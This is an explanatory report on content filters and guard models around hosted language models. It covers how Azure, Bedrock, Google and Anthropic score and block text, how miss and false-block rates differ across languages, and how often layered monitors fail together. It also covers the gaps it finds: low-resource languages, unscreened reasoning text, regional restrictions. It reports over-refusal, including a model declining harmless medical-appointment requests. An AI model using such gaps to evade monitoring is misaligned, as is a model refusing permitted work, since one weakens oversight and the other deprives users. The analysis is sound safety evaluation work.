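# Content filters around hosted language models: whether they make safety consistent across languages, and what they cost

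## How content filters are placed around a hosted language model

A content filter is a classifier, separate from the language model, that screens the text going into or coming out of the model. Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Anthropic and other companies that host language models run such filters on their own servers, between the user and the model, and a filter can stop the exchange when it scores a text as harmful. The model has usually been trained to decline many harmful requests itself, so the filter is a second safeguard. People write to hosted models in many languages, and developers have few labelled examples of harmful text in most of them. A filter might therefore stop a request for help with a violent attack in English but pass the same request in Amharic, a low-resource language (one with little digital text or labelled data to train on). It might also block a harmless medical question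 in Amharic that it would pass in English. Checking for these errors requires knowing where in the service the filter acts, what it measures and what it returns.

### The path of a request

When a user types a question into a chatbot built on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's paid service for accessing OpenAI's models, the chatbot sends it to Microsoft as a prompt. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a set of classification models examines the prompt, and if its category and severity are ones the settings block, the call fails with an HTTP 400 (bad request) error labeled "content_filter". Otherwise, the main model writes an answer, which the classifiers also examine. If they block the answer, the call still succeeds, but the text is missing and the field recording why the answer ended is set to "content_filter". Many applications stream the answer, showing each segment as the model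 completes it, so the user may have read the opening before the filter cuts off the rest.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, hosts models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the filters check the input against each of the customer's policies in parallel. If the input violates any policy, the service discards the main model's work and returns a message prewritten by the customer. The service also checks the model's answer, and if the answer fails, it returns a prewritten message or masks the sensitive parts. On Google's cloud platform, when a filter blocks an answer, it empties the answer field and, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*, gives the model no feedback. The application's developer decides what the user sees, and may pass on the error or show an apology.

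Some text never reaches a filter. According to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, Bedrock's filters skip the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, and customers can mark the user's own words so that the filters ignore system instructions and earlier conversation. For models that work as agents, calling other software to carry out a task, Microsoft offers two more checkpoints in preview, which the customer has to configure. One checks what the agent sends to a tool, and the other checks what the tool returns. If Azure's filter is down or too slow, Microsoft lets the request complete unfiltered and puts an error note in the response, and an evaluator who overlooks that note will count the outage as a failure to detect harm.

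### From text to a score, and from a score to a block

A filter gives a passage one or more numerical scores for each category of harm, and a rule compares those scores with a threshold. Google's filter scores both the probability that the text belongs to a category and the severity of the harm. In a sample response that Google publishes, the answer scored 0.95 for probability (high) and 0.43 for severity (medium) in the "dangerous content" category. For hate speech, it scored 0.11 for probability (negligible) and 0.28 for severity (low). A threshold of "medium and above" would block the answer for dangerous content but not for hate speech. Under Google's stated rule, a threshold of "low and above" would also block it for hate speech, because a low severity rating is enough to meet that threshold.

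The programming interface for Google's cloud platform uses both probability and severity scores by default, while the separate Gemini API for developers blocks on probability alone. Google's *Safety settings* illustrates the difference with the sentences "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might score as more probably unsafe, though a reader might find the second worse. The adjustable filters in the Gemini API are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, so anyone who tests those models without changing the settings is testing the main model plus some fixed protections, such as those for child safety.

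Azure's filters are on by default. The underlying classifiers grade text for severity from 0 to 7, and Microsoft can merge these grades in pairs into a scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6, which stand for safe, low, medium and high. According to Microsoft, the default policy blocks prompts and completions graded medium or high in any of four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm). One text can receive grades in several categories. Under Microsoft's definitions, a message from a bereaved person who describes thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice is low severity and passes, while a request for instructions on how to self-harm is at least medium and is blocked. The default policy also includes yes-or-no detectors, one for jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model round its rules) and others for known text and code in the answer.

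Customers can lower the threshold to low or raise it to high, separately for prompts and completions, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn blocking off. The low setting is the strictest because it blocks content rated low, medium or high, although a table in Microsoft's overview of its guardrails labels it the least restrictive.

Comparisons between filters need care because providers' categories and scores differ in meaning. AWS has a "misconduct" category, for example, while none of Azure's four harm categories is about fraud or malware. A test set full of fraud requests will therefore tend to produce misses on Azure in every language, and better language coverage would not fix them. OpenAI's Moderation API, a filter that developers can call separately, returns scores between 0 and 1 that express the model's confidence. A reply in the Microsoft support thread *OpenAI Content Filtering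 Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API* warns against treating these scores as probabilities. A score of 0.7 on a Korean text is also not guaranteed to correspond to the same chance of harm as 0.7 on an English one.

### Word lists, classifiers and guard models

The oldest kind of filter is a list of forbidden words and phrases. AWS offers one that works by exact match, with a ready-made option for profanity. Because it matches only the text, it treats a slur in a history lesson the same as a slur in an insult, and it catches nothing in languages the list doesn't cover. In Finnish or Turkish, where a single noun can take dozens of forms, the list needs an entry for each form.

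The filters behind Azure's four categories are neural classifiers, which learn from labelled examples how to grade text. Each classifier takes in a whole passage and outputs a fixed set of grades, so it can use context to interpret a word. Microsoft gives "Thanks, I had a blast! You are the bomb!" as an example of text that is safe in the violence category, though a word list containing "bomb" would have blocked it. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for Azure AI Content Safety, the product that supplies the classifiers, says the system may still fail to analyse content in context. What a classifier learns also depends on its examples, and Microsoft names only eight languages in which it trained and tested these classifiers.

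A guard model, such as one of Meta's Llama Guard models, is a language model trained to filter requests or answers by labelling them safe or unsafe. It typically reads the conversation along with a written list of prohibited categories, then generates its label as text, usually the word "safe", or "unsafe" with the category that applies. The probability it assigns to the word "unsafe" can serve as a score to compare with a threshold. Its general training may have covered dozens of languages, so some of its ability to label harm can carry over to languages with no labelled safety data. A guard model costs more to run than a small classifier.

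### Blocks and refusals

A block occurs when a filter outside the main model stops an exchange, whereas a refusal is an answer in which the main model itself declines. A provider can fix a wrongful block by adjusting the filter, but must change the model or its instructions to fix a wrongful refusal.

Providers' own labels make it harder to distinguish a filter's block from a model's refusal. Several recent Claude models come with classifiers that can decline a request. When one does, the service returns an ordinary successful response (HTTP 200) with the stop reason "refusal", according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Anthropic's documentation from the time of Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained the same code as Claude refusing because of safety concerns. A refusal that Claude writes itself arrives as normal text, so a researcher who counts "refusal" codes is counting classifier blocks and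 would have to search the answers, for example for apologies, to count the model's own refusals.

Anthropic's fallback option lets developers have the service pass a blocked request to another Claude model, which answers it. The response names the model that answered. For about an hour, the service may also send later turns of that conversation straight to the substitute model. Someone who saved only the text would credit the answer to the wrong model and would not know that a block had occurred.

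Google uses the code "OTHER" when it rejects a prompt for a reason that has no code of its own. Next to this code, Google reminds developers that the interface does not support all languages. An evaluator who counts "OTHER" as a safety block could therefore mistake an unsupported language for a strictly filtered one.

Ordinary users don't see the codes that could distinguish a filter block from a model refusal. On Bedrock the customer writes the block message, which can sound just like a model refusal. Developers can also struggle to tell the two apart. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters set to Lowest*, complained on Microsoft's support forum that the service kept declining harmless requests, such as booking medical appointments, even after the violence and self-harm filters were set to their loosest level. One reply blamed a fixed safety layer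 and the jailbreak detector. A Microsoft moderator suggested creating a new filter and trying GPT-5.1 or 5.2, because GPT-5.4 seemed more restrictive. Moving the deployment to another region then solved the problem, and the first respondent came to see server load as a plausible cause. Since Azure reports a block as an error or a "content_filter" code, the sentence "I cannot assist" more likely came from the model than from the filter. But nobody in the thread posted the codes, and this is a single unverified complaint.

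### Counting the errors

Testers measure a filter by comparing its output with human judgements of which texts are harmful and which are harmless. Microsoft describes measuring its own system this way. Suppose, using invented counts, that testers send one filter 100 harmful and 400 harmless requests in each of three languages.

| Language | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, let through | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, let through |
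|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 20 | 380 |
| B | 90 | 10 | 100 | 300 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 20 | 380 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the filter lets through, which in language A is 10 out of 100, or 10%. Recall is the share of harmful items that it blocks, 90%. The false-block rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks, here 20 out of 400, or 5%. Neither rate depends on the ratio of harmful to harmless items in the test set, so both are suitable for comparing languages.

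The share of harmful text a filter catches and the share of harmless text it blocks both depend on the threshold, the score above which the filter blocks text. Lowering the threshold raises both. Microsoft gives the example of a games company, which might accept more false blocks in a game for children than in one for adults.

Discrimination is how well a filter's scores separate harmful from harmless texts, before anyone picks a threshold. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a random harmful text scores above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three harmful texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.45, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. If the filter gave the same texts half these scores in another language, the AUC would stay the same, but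 a threshold of 0.5 would catch none of the harmful texts instead of two. A filter can therefore have a high AUC in every language and still give very unequal protection at a shared threshold.

Measurements of a filter apply only to the version tested. AWS updates the models behind its filters automatically, so a measurement on Bedrock can go out of date even if the customer changes no settings. Google leaves the configurable filter unchanged after it releases a version of a model.

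### What consistency across languages requires

Consistency across languages has two separate requirements. A harmful request should be equally likely to get through in every language, and a harmless request should be equally likely to be blocked in every language.

The filter in the table meets the first demand between languages A and B, with a miss rate of 10% in each. It fails the second, because it blocks 25% of harmless requests in B but only 5% in A. Between A and C, it meets the second demand, with a false-block rate of 5% in each, but fails the first, because its miss rate in C is 40%. The language gap is the difference in an error rate between the best-served and the worst-served language. Across all three languages, it is 30 percentage points for misses and 20 for false blocks. A single accuracy figure would hide these differences. The filter handles 88% of requests correctly in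 C and 78% in B, so C looks better served, although four times as many harmful requests get through there.

Equal rates across languages don't show that a filter works well, since one that blocked nothing in any language would satisfy both demands. Comparing the rates also requires test sets labelled to the same standard. Microsoft points out that a word or image may be offensive in one culture and not in another, so if testers translate an English test set and keep its labels, some of those labels may be wrong. The public's safety also depends on the whole service, because the main model may refuse some of what the filter lets through.

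A provider could lower the threshold for language C alone. The filter would then catch more of the 40 harmful requests it now misses, but it would also block more harmless ones. C can match A in both harmful requests caught and harmless requests blocked only if, at some threshold, the filter separates harmful from harmless text as well in C as in A.

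## What a filter can do to a safety gap between languages, in theory

A user receives a harmful answer in a given language only if the main model complies with the request and the filter blocks neither the request nor the answer. For that language, let m be the chance that the model complies with a harmful request, and let r be the filter's recall on the exchanges in which the model complies, meaning the share of them it blocks. The leak rate, or the chance that a harmful request brings the user a harmful answer, is then m(1 − r).

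### The leak rate in two languages

As an invented example, suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests in English and 10% in Amharic. The table gives the leak rates without a filter and with each of three filters.

| Filter's recall (English, Amharic) | Leak rate, English | Leak rate, Amharic | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 2% | 10% | 8 points | 5 |
| 90%, 90% | 0.2% | 1% | 0.8 points | 5 |
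| 95%, 60% | 0.1% | 4% | 3.9 points | 40 |
| 90%, 98% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0 points | 1 |

If the filter has 90% recall in both languages, it removes 90% of the leaks in each. The gap in percentage points shrinks to a tenth of its size, but a harmful request in Amharic is still five times as likely to succeed as one in English. If recall is 95% in English and 60% in Amharic, the gap in points still falls by about half, but the request in Amharic becomes 40 times as likely to succeed.

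The ratio after filtering is the model's own ratio multiplied by the ratio of the filter's miss rates, here 5 × (40% ÷ 5%). A filter therefore lowers the ratio only if its miss rate is lower in Amharic than in English. To remove the difference, its miss rate in Amharic would have to be one-fifth of its miss rate in English, as in the last row. That would be hard to achieve in a language with far fewer labelled examples.

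Whether the filter with 95% and 60% recall has made the service fairer depends on the measure. Per 1,000 harmful requests, it prevents 60 harmful answers in Amharic and 19 in English, so its absolute benefit is larger in Amharic. The ratio between the two languages' rates of harmful answers matters more when people can choose their language, because it shows how much someone seeking a harmful answer would gain by switching.

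The gap in percentage points can widen too. If recall were 95% in English and only 10% in Amharic, the leak rates would be 0.1% and 9%, a gap of 8.9 points, up from 8. This happens whenever the filter prevents fewer harmful answers per 1,000 requests in Amharic than in English. But adding a filter doesn't raise the leak rate in any language unless the provider relaxes the model's own refusals because it trusts the filter.

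### Recall where the model has failed

Testers usually measure recall on a whole set of harmful requests, including ones the main model would have refused anyway. Suppose they send 1,000 such requests in Amharic, of which the model refuses 900 and answers 100. The filter catches 855 of the refused requests (95%) but only 60 of the answered ones. Its recall on the whole set is 91.5%, and putting that figure into the formula gives a predicted leak rate of 0.85%. The true rate is 4%, because 40 of the 1,000 requests got past both safeguards.

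The prediction fails because it treats the two safeguards as independent. Engineers call the use of several safeguards in a row defence in depth. It is appealing because, if the layers fail independently, an attack's probability of success is the product of each layer's probability of missing it (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) favours defence in depth because no single technique guarantees enough safety, but examines how far different techniques share their failures.

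*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured this overlap using several versions of 647 harmful requests from English benchmarks. Google's Gemma-4-31B was the main model, and four guard models served as filters, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Every guard model caught a larger share of the requests that Gemma refused than of those it answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. On the versions that Gemma answered most often, Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the refused requests and 4% of the answered ones. WildGuard, another guard model, had an AUC of 0.96 on those versions but caught only 47% of the requests that Gemma answered. Karne traces the overlap to features of wording that both the model and the filters used to judge harm.

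Karne didn't compare languages, so the size of the overlap in Amharic or Tamil is unknown, but there is reason to expect a large one. According to *SAGE* (2026), a proposal for layered safeguards, layers that share training data, base models, policy categories or infrastructure fail together. A main model and a guard model may both have learned a low-resource language from the same small stock of web text. *SAGE* also limits how much safety can be claimed from adding layers. If a common cause, such as a dialect none of them learned, may disable every layer on 3% of harmful requests, more layers can't establish a joint miss rate below 3%.

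Safeguards that work differently may be less likely to miss the same cases. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested checks on the actions of AI agents. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of harmful actions, and 5.2% got past both. If their misses were independent, only 1.1% would have. When Yang paired one of these judges with a list of fixed rules, the share that got past both was close to what independence predicts. The test didn't include attackers who adapted to the checks, and it didn't compare languages.

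### Harmless requests

A harmless request is wrongly stopped if either the main model refuses it or the filter blocks it. If the model refuses a fraction a of harmless requests, and the filter blocks a fraction f of those the model would have answered, the chance of a wrong stop is a + (1 − a)f.

Suppose a model refuses 2% of harmless requests in English and 5% in Amharic, and a filter then blocks 1% of the remaining harmless requests in English and 10% in Amharic. In total, about 3% of harmless requests are refused or blocked in English and 14.5% in Amharic, so the filter widens the gap from 3 points to 11.5. If the filter instead blocked 10% of the remaining requests in both languages, the totals would be 11.8% and 14.5%. The gap would shrink to 2.7 points, but only because more harmless requests in English would be blocked.

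When the rates are low, the formula is close to simple addition. A filter can cut a leak rate to a small fraction of its former value, but it can't reduce the rate of wrong stops below the rate at which the model itself wrongly refuses requests.

The more a filter's errors overlap with the model's, the less useful it is against harmful requests, but the less damage it does on harmless ones. If both wrongly reject the same harmless text, the filter adds no new error.

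### One threshold for every language

A simple model, again with invented figures, shows how using the same threshold in every language affects recall and false blocks. Suppose a filter's scores on harmless English text follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and its scores on harmful English text follow N(2,1). In Amharic, scores on harmless text also follow N(0,1), but scores on harmful text follow N(1,1), closer to the harmless scores. In Korean, the two curves are as far apart as in English, but both sit one unit lower, at N(−1,1) and N(1,1).

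| Language | AUC | Threshold 1.5: harmful caught | Threshold 1.5: harmless blocked | Threshold 0.5: harmful caught | Threshold 0.5: harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.92 | 69% | 7% | 93% | 31% |
| Amharic | 0.76 | 31% | 7% | 69% | 31% |
| Korean | 0.92 | 31% | 0.6% | 69% | 7% |

At a shared threshold of 1.5, the filter catches 69% of harmful text in English but only 31% in both Amharic and Korean. A tester who measured only misses could not tell the Amharic and Korean problems apart. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 for Korean gives the same recall and false-block rate as in English. Lowering it to 0.5 for Amharic also raises recall to 69%, but the filter then blocks 31% of harmless requests, up from 7%.

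Amharic does even worse when the main model's failures are included. Suppose the model again complies with 2% of harmful requests in English and 10% in Amharic, and the filter has the recall shown in the table on those exchanges. At the shared threshold, the leak rates are 0.6% for English and 6.9% for Amharic. Lowering the Amharic threshold to 0.5 reduces its leak rate to 3.1%, still about five times the English rate. Matching the English rate would require an Amharic threshold of about −0.54, which would block 71% of harmless Amharic requests.

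Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, drew the same distinction for classifiers of toxic comments. They compared comments that mention a particular identity group with all other comments, and separated cases in which the group's scores are shifted from cases in which the classifier can't tell harmful from harmless comments within the group. The AUC within a group doesn't detect a pure shift, so they added measures that compare the group's scores with those of the other comments. Someone testing a filter therefore needs both the AUC within each language and the error rates at the threshold in use.

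The limits of separate thresholds also follow from a general result. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), whose main example is credit scoring, showed that a separate threshold for each group can equalise recall. Equalising both error rates is harder, because every group must then have a combination of errors that the classifier can achieve for the worst-served group. In the example, the provider could give English and Amharic the same two error rates only by deliberately making the English filter worse. Hardt and colleagues consider this an advantage because the decision-maker bears the consequences of poor classification and so has a reason to improve it.

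Measurements on related systems suggest that both faults occur together in real languages. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three companies' interfaces that sort requests by what the user wants and return a probability for each option. An application can act automatically when the top probability clears a threshold and pass other requests to a person. On one of the interfaces, the threshold that kept errors within 5% ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across 51 languages. Even when each language had its own threshold for that error rate, the share of requests handled automatically was 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than in the average other language.

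Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, found a similar pattern in 25 models that choose among fixed options. A confidence threshold that gave 95% accuracy in English gave 90% in Tamil. The models' confidence also ranked right answers above wrong ones less reliably in Tamil, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.90 in English. A separate threshold for Tamil raised accuracy to 95%, but the models were then confident enough to answer only 60% of questions, compared with 85% in English. Finding such thresholds takes labelled data. With 50 examples per language, accuracy on new items averaged 93.7%, and with 500 it averaged 94.9%. Yao and colleagues' requests were everyday commands to an assistant, and content safety was only one of Du and colleagues' seven categories, so these figures show how thresholds behave across languages but don't give the error rates of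 any particular filter.

### Four causes of uneven filters

Scarce training data is the most obvious reason for poor separation. Most labelled examples are in English, and developers often fill the gap with machine translation. For *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained a small safety classifier for 100 languages by translating about 30,000 labelled English examples into 12 other languages and relying on similarities between languages to cover the rest. They observe that learning transfers better to related or well-resourced languages than to distant low-resource ones. They also criticise earlier multilingual filters for training on translated or synthetic text, which misses linguistic and cultural subtleties. A filter trained only on translated threats may give a low score to a threat written in local slang, which moves harmful scores towards harmless ones, as in the Amharic example.

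Testing on machine translations can also hide how much worse a filter performs in other languages. Bansal and Mishra used machine-translated test sets for every language except English. When Du and colleagues gave models the same questions translated by people and by a language model, the models were more accurate on the language model's version in all 23 comparisons. On a reading test in Tamil, scores were 15.3 points lower than in English with the human translation, but only 6.2 points lower with the machine translation. A filter both trained and tested on translations may therefore seem more consistent across languages than it is for its users.

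A filter is miscalibrated when its scores don't match the true chance of harm. If it is well calibrated, about 90% of the texts it scores at 0.9 are harmful. A guard model can rank texts well and still be badly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found this in Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the most accurate guard models it compared. Miscalibration can also vary by language. In Du and colleagues' tests, accuracy outside English fell by 3.5 points on average, while confidence fell by only 1.8 points, and the mismatch was largest on safety questions in Swahili.

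*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) shows how far scores can drift between languages. On harmless texts that resemble hate speech, an open toxicity classifier's typical score was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With the threshold at 0.5, Portuguese speakers face more false blocks and French speakers more misses. A separate threshold for each language would even this out if the classifier distinguished harmful from harmless texts well, as in the Korean example. This classifier hardly did so in any language, so new thresholds would mostly trade false blocks for misses.

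Good calibration in every language would not guarantee equal protection either. If a well-calibrated filter is poor at distinguishing harmful from harmless text in one language, it will seldom give harmful text in that language a score above 0.9. A shared threshold of 0.9 would then let more harmful text through in that language than in others.

Many people mix languages in one message or write a language in another script, as Hindi speakers often do when they type in Latin letters. Training sets organised by language tend to leave such text out. Sabadin and colleagues tested a word list on Hindi in Latin letters, and it matched nothing because its Hindi entries were in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi. It therefore blocked no harmless text, so a tester who counted only false blocks would have judged Hindi the best-served language. Three guard models separated hateful from harmless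 text in this romanised Hindi little better than chance, though the toxicity classifier did somewhat better. Mixing languages also makes it harder to use a separate threshold for each language, because there is no obvious threshold for a message that is half Hindi and half English.

Some harms depend on a particular culture, such as an insult tied to caste or a dangerous local remedy. An English training set has few examples of these, and translating it adds none. Newer test sets have begun to measure such harms directly. *IndicGuard* (2026) scores culture-specific harms separately from generic ones in 11 languages, and *UbuntuGuard* (2026) draws on local contexts in ten African languages, with topics that include health, religion and politics. Building such sets takes people who know both the culture and the language, and they can be hard to find. *UbuntuGuard* used native speakers to check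 a sample of translations in four languages, then applied the quality cut-off from those checks to the others. It acknowledges that translation quality may vary across languages.

Even native speakers may disagree about what counts as harmful. In the French part of the test set that Sabadin and colleagues used, native-speaking annotators labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless look-alikes as hateful. If a filter blocks one of those texts, it is scored as a false block, though many of the annotators would say the filter was right to block it.

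## What providers publish about the languages their filters cover

A filter can return a score for text in a language its developers never checked. When a provider lists a language, it may mean only that the filter accepts text in that language, or that developers trained or tested the filter on it. None of these claims includes the filter's miss rate or false-block rate in that language, which are needed to compare its performance across languages.

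### What a listed language promises

Microsoft says in a post on its community site that it trained Azure's text filter on more than 100 languages but designed it to support eight: English, German, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese. In its documentation of the default policy, Microsoft lists the same eight as the languages on which it specifically trained and tested the filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm.

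The two statements are consistent if the filter's general training covered more than 100 languages but its labelled examples of harm covered only eight. In that case, Azure's filter can process Turkish, but it rates a Turkish threat based on examples of threats in other languages. Microsoft warns that quality might vary outside the eight languages and tells customers to run their own tests.

AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists a language as "optimized and supported" if AWS tuned and tested the filter's models for it, and as "supported" if AWS tested the models without tuning them. AWS gives no pass mark for the tests, so the filter could miss much more in a "supported" language than in English. AWS warns that its filters are ineffective in languages it doesn't support, while Microsoft warns of varying quality. Neither company gives error rates, so a customer can't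 tell whether Bedrock's filters do worse than Azure's in unlisted languages.

Google's cloud division sells a separate filter called Model Armor, which screens prompts and answers. The 8 June 2025 entry in Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* lists nine languages in which Google tested the harm and jailbreak filters. The filters can also work in other languages, according to the entry, but the quality of the results varies. For the filters built into Gemini, Google refers developers to a list of languages that Gemini itself supports. That list doesn't show how well the filters work in each language, because a model may write fluently in a language that its filter handles badly.

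### Which languages the lists include

| Filter | Languages named | Provider's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, four harm categories | 8 | Trained and tested |
| Model Armor, harm and jailbreak filters | 9 | Tested |
| Bedrock, Classic tier | 3 | Tuned and tested |
| Bedrock, Standard tier | 84 entries | 17 tuned and tested, 67 tested only |

Bedrock's 84 entries cover about 80 languages, because AWS counts some languages once for each script. Google's nine languages are Azure's eight plus Korean. AWS's 17 optimized entries include all nine and add Arabic, Dutch, Finnish, Hindi, Norwegian, Polish, Swedish and Vietnamese. The companies have therefore concentrated on much the same languages, most of them European or East Asian. Bengali, Indonesian, Russian, Turkish, Urdu and Swahili appear only among the languages that AWS tested without tuning.

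AWS's language list for Bedrock's content filters omits Amharic, Hausa, Somali and Zulu, and AWS warns that its hate and violence filters are ineffective in those languages. The list includes Russian, Bulgarian and Serbian in Latin letters but not Hindi in Latin letters, though many Hindi speakers type that way. For Chinese, AWS tuned the filter for simplified characters; it tested the filter on the traditional characters used in Taiwan but didn't tune it for them. Microsoft lists "Chinese" without distinguishing between the two scripts.

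Developers of guard models that anyone can download differ widely in how many languages they claim to cover. Meta lists eight for Llama Guard 3, released in 2024. Microsoft's list for Azure shares six of these but has Japanese and Chinese instead of Hindi and Thai. Alibaba claims 119 languages and dialects for Qwen3Guard, released in 2025, the same number it gives for Qwen3, the general model it built the filter from. Such a long list may reflect the languages the underlying model can read more than those in which developers collected harmful examples. WildGuard's developers, by contrast, trained it on English data.

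### Functions with shorter lists

Some of a filter's functions may not work in every language on the provider's main list. According to Microsoft's *Language support*, Azure's copyright check, which detects known text and code and is part of the default policy, works only in English. A Spanish chatbot on the default settings therefore has harm filters that Microsoft tested in Spanish, but a copyright check that doesn't support Spanish.

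Microsoft sets the same limit for groundedness detection, which checks whether the documents supplied to the model support its answer. Customers can also define their own categories of unwanted content, but Microsoft says these currently work well only in English. A bank in Milan that wants to block a kind of fraud outside Azure's standard categories can't rely on custom categories in Italian, even though Italian is one of the eight tested languages.

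AWS lists only English, French and Spanish for Bedrock's word filter and for its check of answers against source documents. The filter for sensitive information, such as personal details, covers 17 languages. The longest list, with 100 entries, is for "denied topics", which blocks subjects the customer has described in a short definition. It includes Amharic, Hausa, Somali, Zulu, and Hindi written in Latin letters.

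A Bedrock customer could therefore try to make up for the missing Amharic content filter by defining violent threats as a denied topic. AWS tested the denied-topics function in Amharic but didn't tune it for the language, and the customer would have to check how well a short definition substitutes for a trained harm category. The language lists are also easy to confuse, because AWS introduces the denied-topics list as one for "text-based content filtering". Someone who found Amharic there could wrongly conclude that the hate and violence filters cover it.

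### Settings and places that narrow coverage

Whether a filter covers a language can also depend on how the customer set it up. Bedrock's older Classic tier supports only English, French and Spanish. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* recommends the newer Standard tier for applications that handle several languages, but a customer with an existing Classic filter has to change the filter's settings to switch. If a company adds German to its chatbot without making that change, the filter will be ineffective in German, according to AWS.

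The Standard tier also requires cross-Region inference, which allows AWS to process text on servers in another region. A hospital or public agency that has to keep its data in one region can therefore use only the Classic tier, which covers three languages.

Google's customers face a similar choice. Google Cloud's *Feature availability for templates by region* lists eight regions where Model Armor lacks multi-language detection if the customer requires data to stay in the country. They are in Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom, Canada and Brazil. An earlier version of the page, *Feature availability by region*, stated that the harm and jailbreak filters "support English only" in regions with limited support.

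Google's nine tested languages include Japanese and Portuguese, but a company that must keep its data in Japan or Brazil can't turn on multi-language detection there. A customer that must keep its data in Seoul gets the filter for sensitive data but no harm filter. Since 27 August 2026, Google has let customers lift the restriction on where it processes data while keeping stored data in place. This restores the missing functions but means sending text abroad.

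Google Cloud's *Create and manage templates* describes multi-language detection as optional even where it is available. A developer can state the language of a text when sending it to Model Armor. Until February 2026, Model Armor compared this label with the language it detected and skipped the request if they differed. A message correctly labelled as Portuguese could therefore go unscreened if the software mistook it for Spanish. Model Armor now accepts the developer's label without checking it. This prevents such skips, but a wrong label can now lead the filter to evaluate a text as the wrong language, and no single label fits a message that mixes Hindi and English.

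On 5 March 2026, Google Cloud announced improvements to the "translation process" for non-English requests. This suggests that Model Armor translates at least some text before scoring it, presumably into English. Translation would let one English filter handle many languages, but the filter would score only the translated text. It could miss a slang threat that was translated into a harmless phrase, or block a harmless idiom that was translated literally. Reliance on translation could also explain the regional gaps, which Google attributes to services that might process data elsewhere.

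### What accuracy figures exist

OpenAI has published more about accuracy than Microsoft or AWS include with their language lists, but most of its figures compare one model with its predecessor. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes an internal test in 40 languages. The new model scored 42% higher than the previous one overall and improved in 98% of the languages (39 of 40). In low-resource languages such as Khmer and Swati, the gain was 70%. The largest gains were in Telugu (6.4 times), Bengali (5.6 times) and Marathi (4.6 times).

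OpenAI measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and the curve shows how precision changes as a lower threshold raises recall. A perfect filter scores 1. Unlike the AUC, the AUPRC depends on how common harmful texts are in the test set. A filter that scored texts at random would get about 0.5 if half were harmful and about 0.01 if one in a hundred were. Scores in two languages are therefore comparable only if the test sets contain similar shares of harmful text.

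If OpenAI's multiples refer to AUPRC, which can't exceed 1, the older model scored at most 0.16 in Telugu and 0.18 in Bengali, though it accepted text in both languages. The multiples alone aren't enough to work out the new model's scores, because a 6.4-fold rise could take a score from 0.05 to 0.32 or from 0.15 to 0.96.

OpenAI also reported that the new model did better in nine other languages, including Polish, Vietnamese and Indonesian, than the old model did in English. This is progress for people who write in those languages. But the new model also improved in English, so the comparison doesn't measure the remaining gap between English and a language like Polish.

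A later document, OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2 June 2026), gives scores for 13 categories of harm, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, but doesn't divide them by language. OpenAI ran these evaluations when it released the model in September 2024, and the public test sets the document names include tweets, posts from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront and a set of toxic comments, all in English. The document repeats that accuracy improved across forty languages but adds nothing else about languages. OpenAI's current developer guide doesn't list languages either. It warns that upgrades to the model may require developers to recalibrate any rules based on its scores, which a developer with users in ten languages would have to do for each language.

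Between March 2025 and October 2026, Google announced better detection or fewer false positives at least ten times in the Model Armor release notes, without giving an error rate for any language. An update could reduce false blocks in English but increase them in Korean, and customers would find out only by running their own tests. The filter version can also depend on the region. Google made version 3 of its filters the stable version in September 2026 but kept version 1 in Seoul.

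Meta's documentation for Llama Guard 3 gives a combined accuracy score and a false-positive rate for individual languages. Meta measured these on its own test set, and a company that hosts the model may choose a different threshold, so the figures don't apply directly to a deployed service.

### Results by language in system cards

Developers often publish a system card with a new model, describing the model's abilities and safety test results. These tests can cover several languages, but they typically measure whether the final answer was harmful. A low rate of harmful answers doesn't show whether the main model refused the requests or a filter blocked them. To measure what the filter adds in each language, a developer would have to run the same requests with the filter on and off.

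Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, includes safety results for seven languages. According to *Section 8*, a third party's summary of the card, the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of requests that broke Anthropic's rules, with minimal differences across Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The result is encouraging for these languages, but all are widely spoken and none is as poorly served as Amharic or Khmer.

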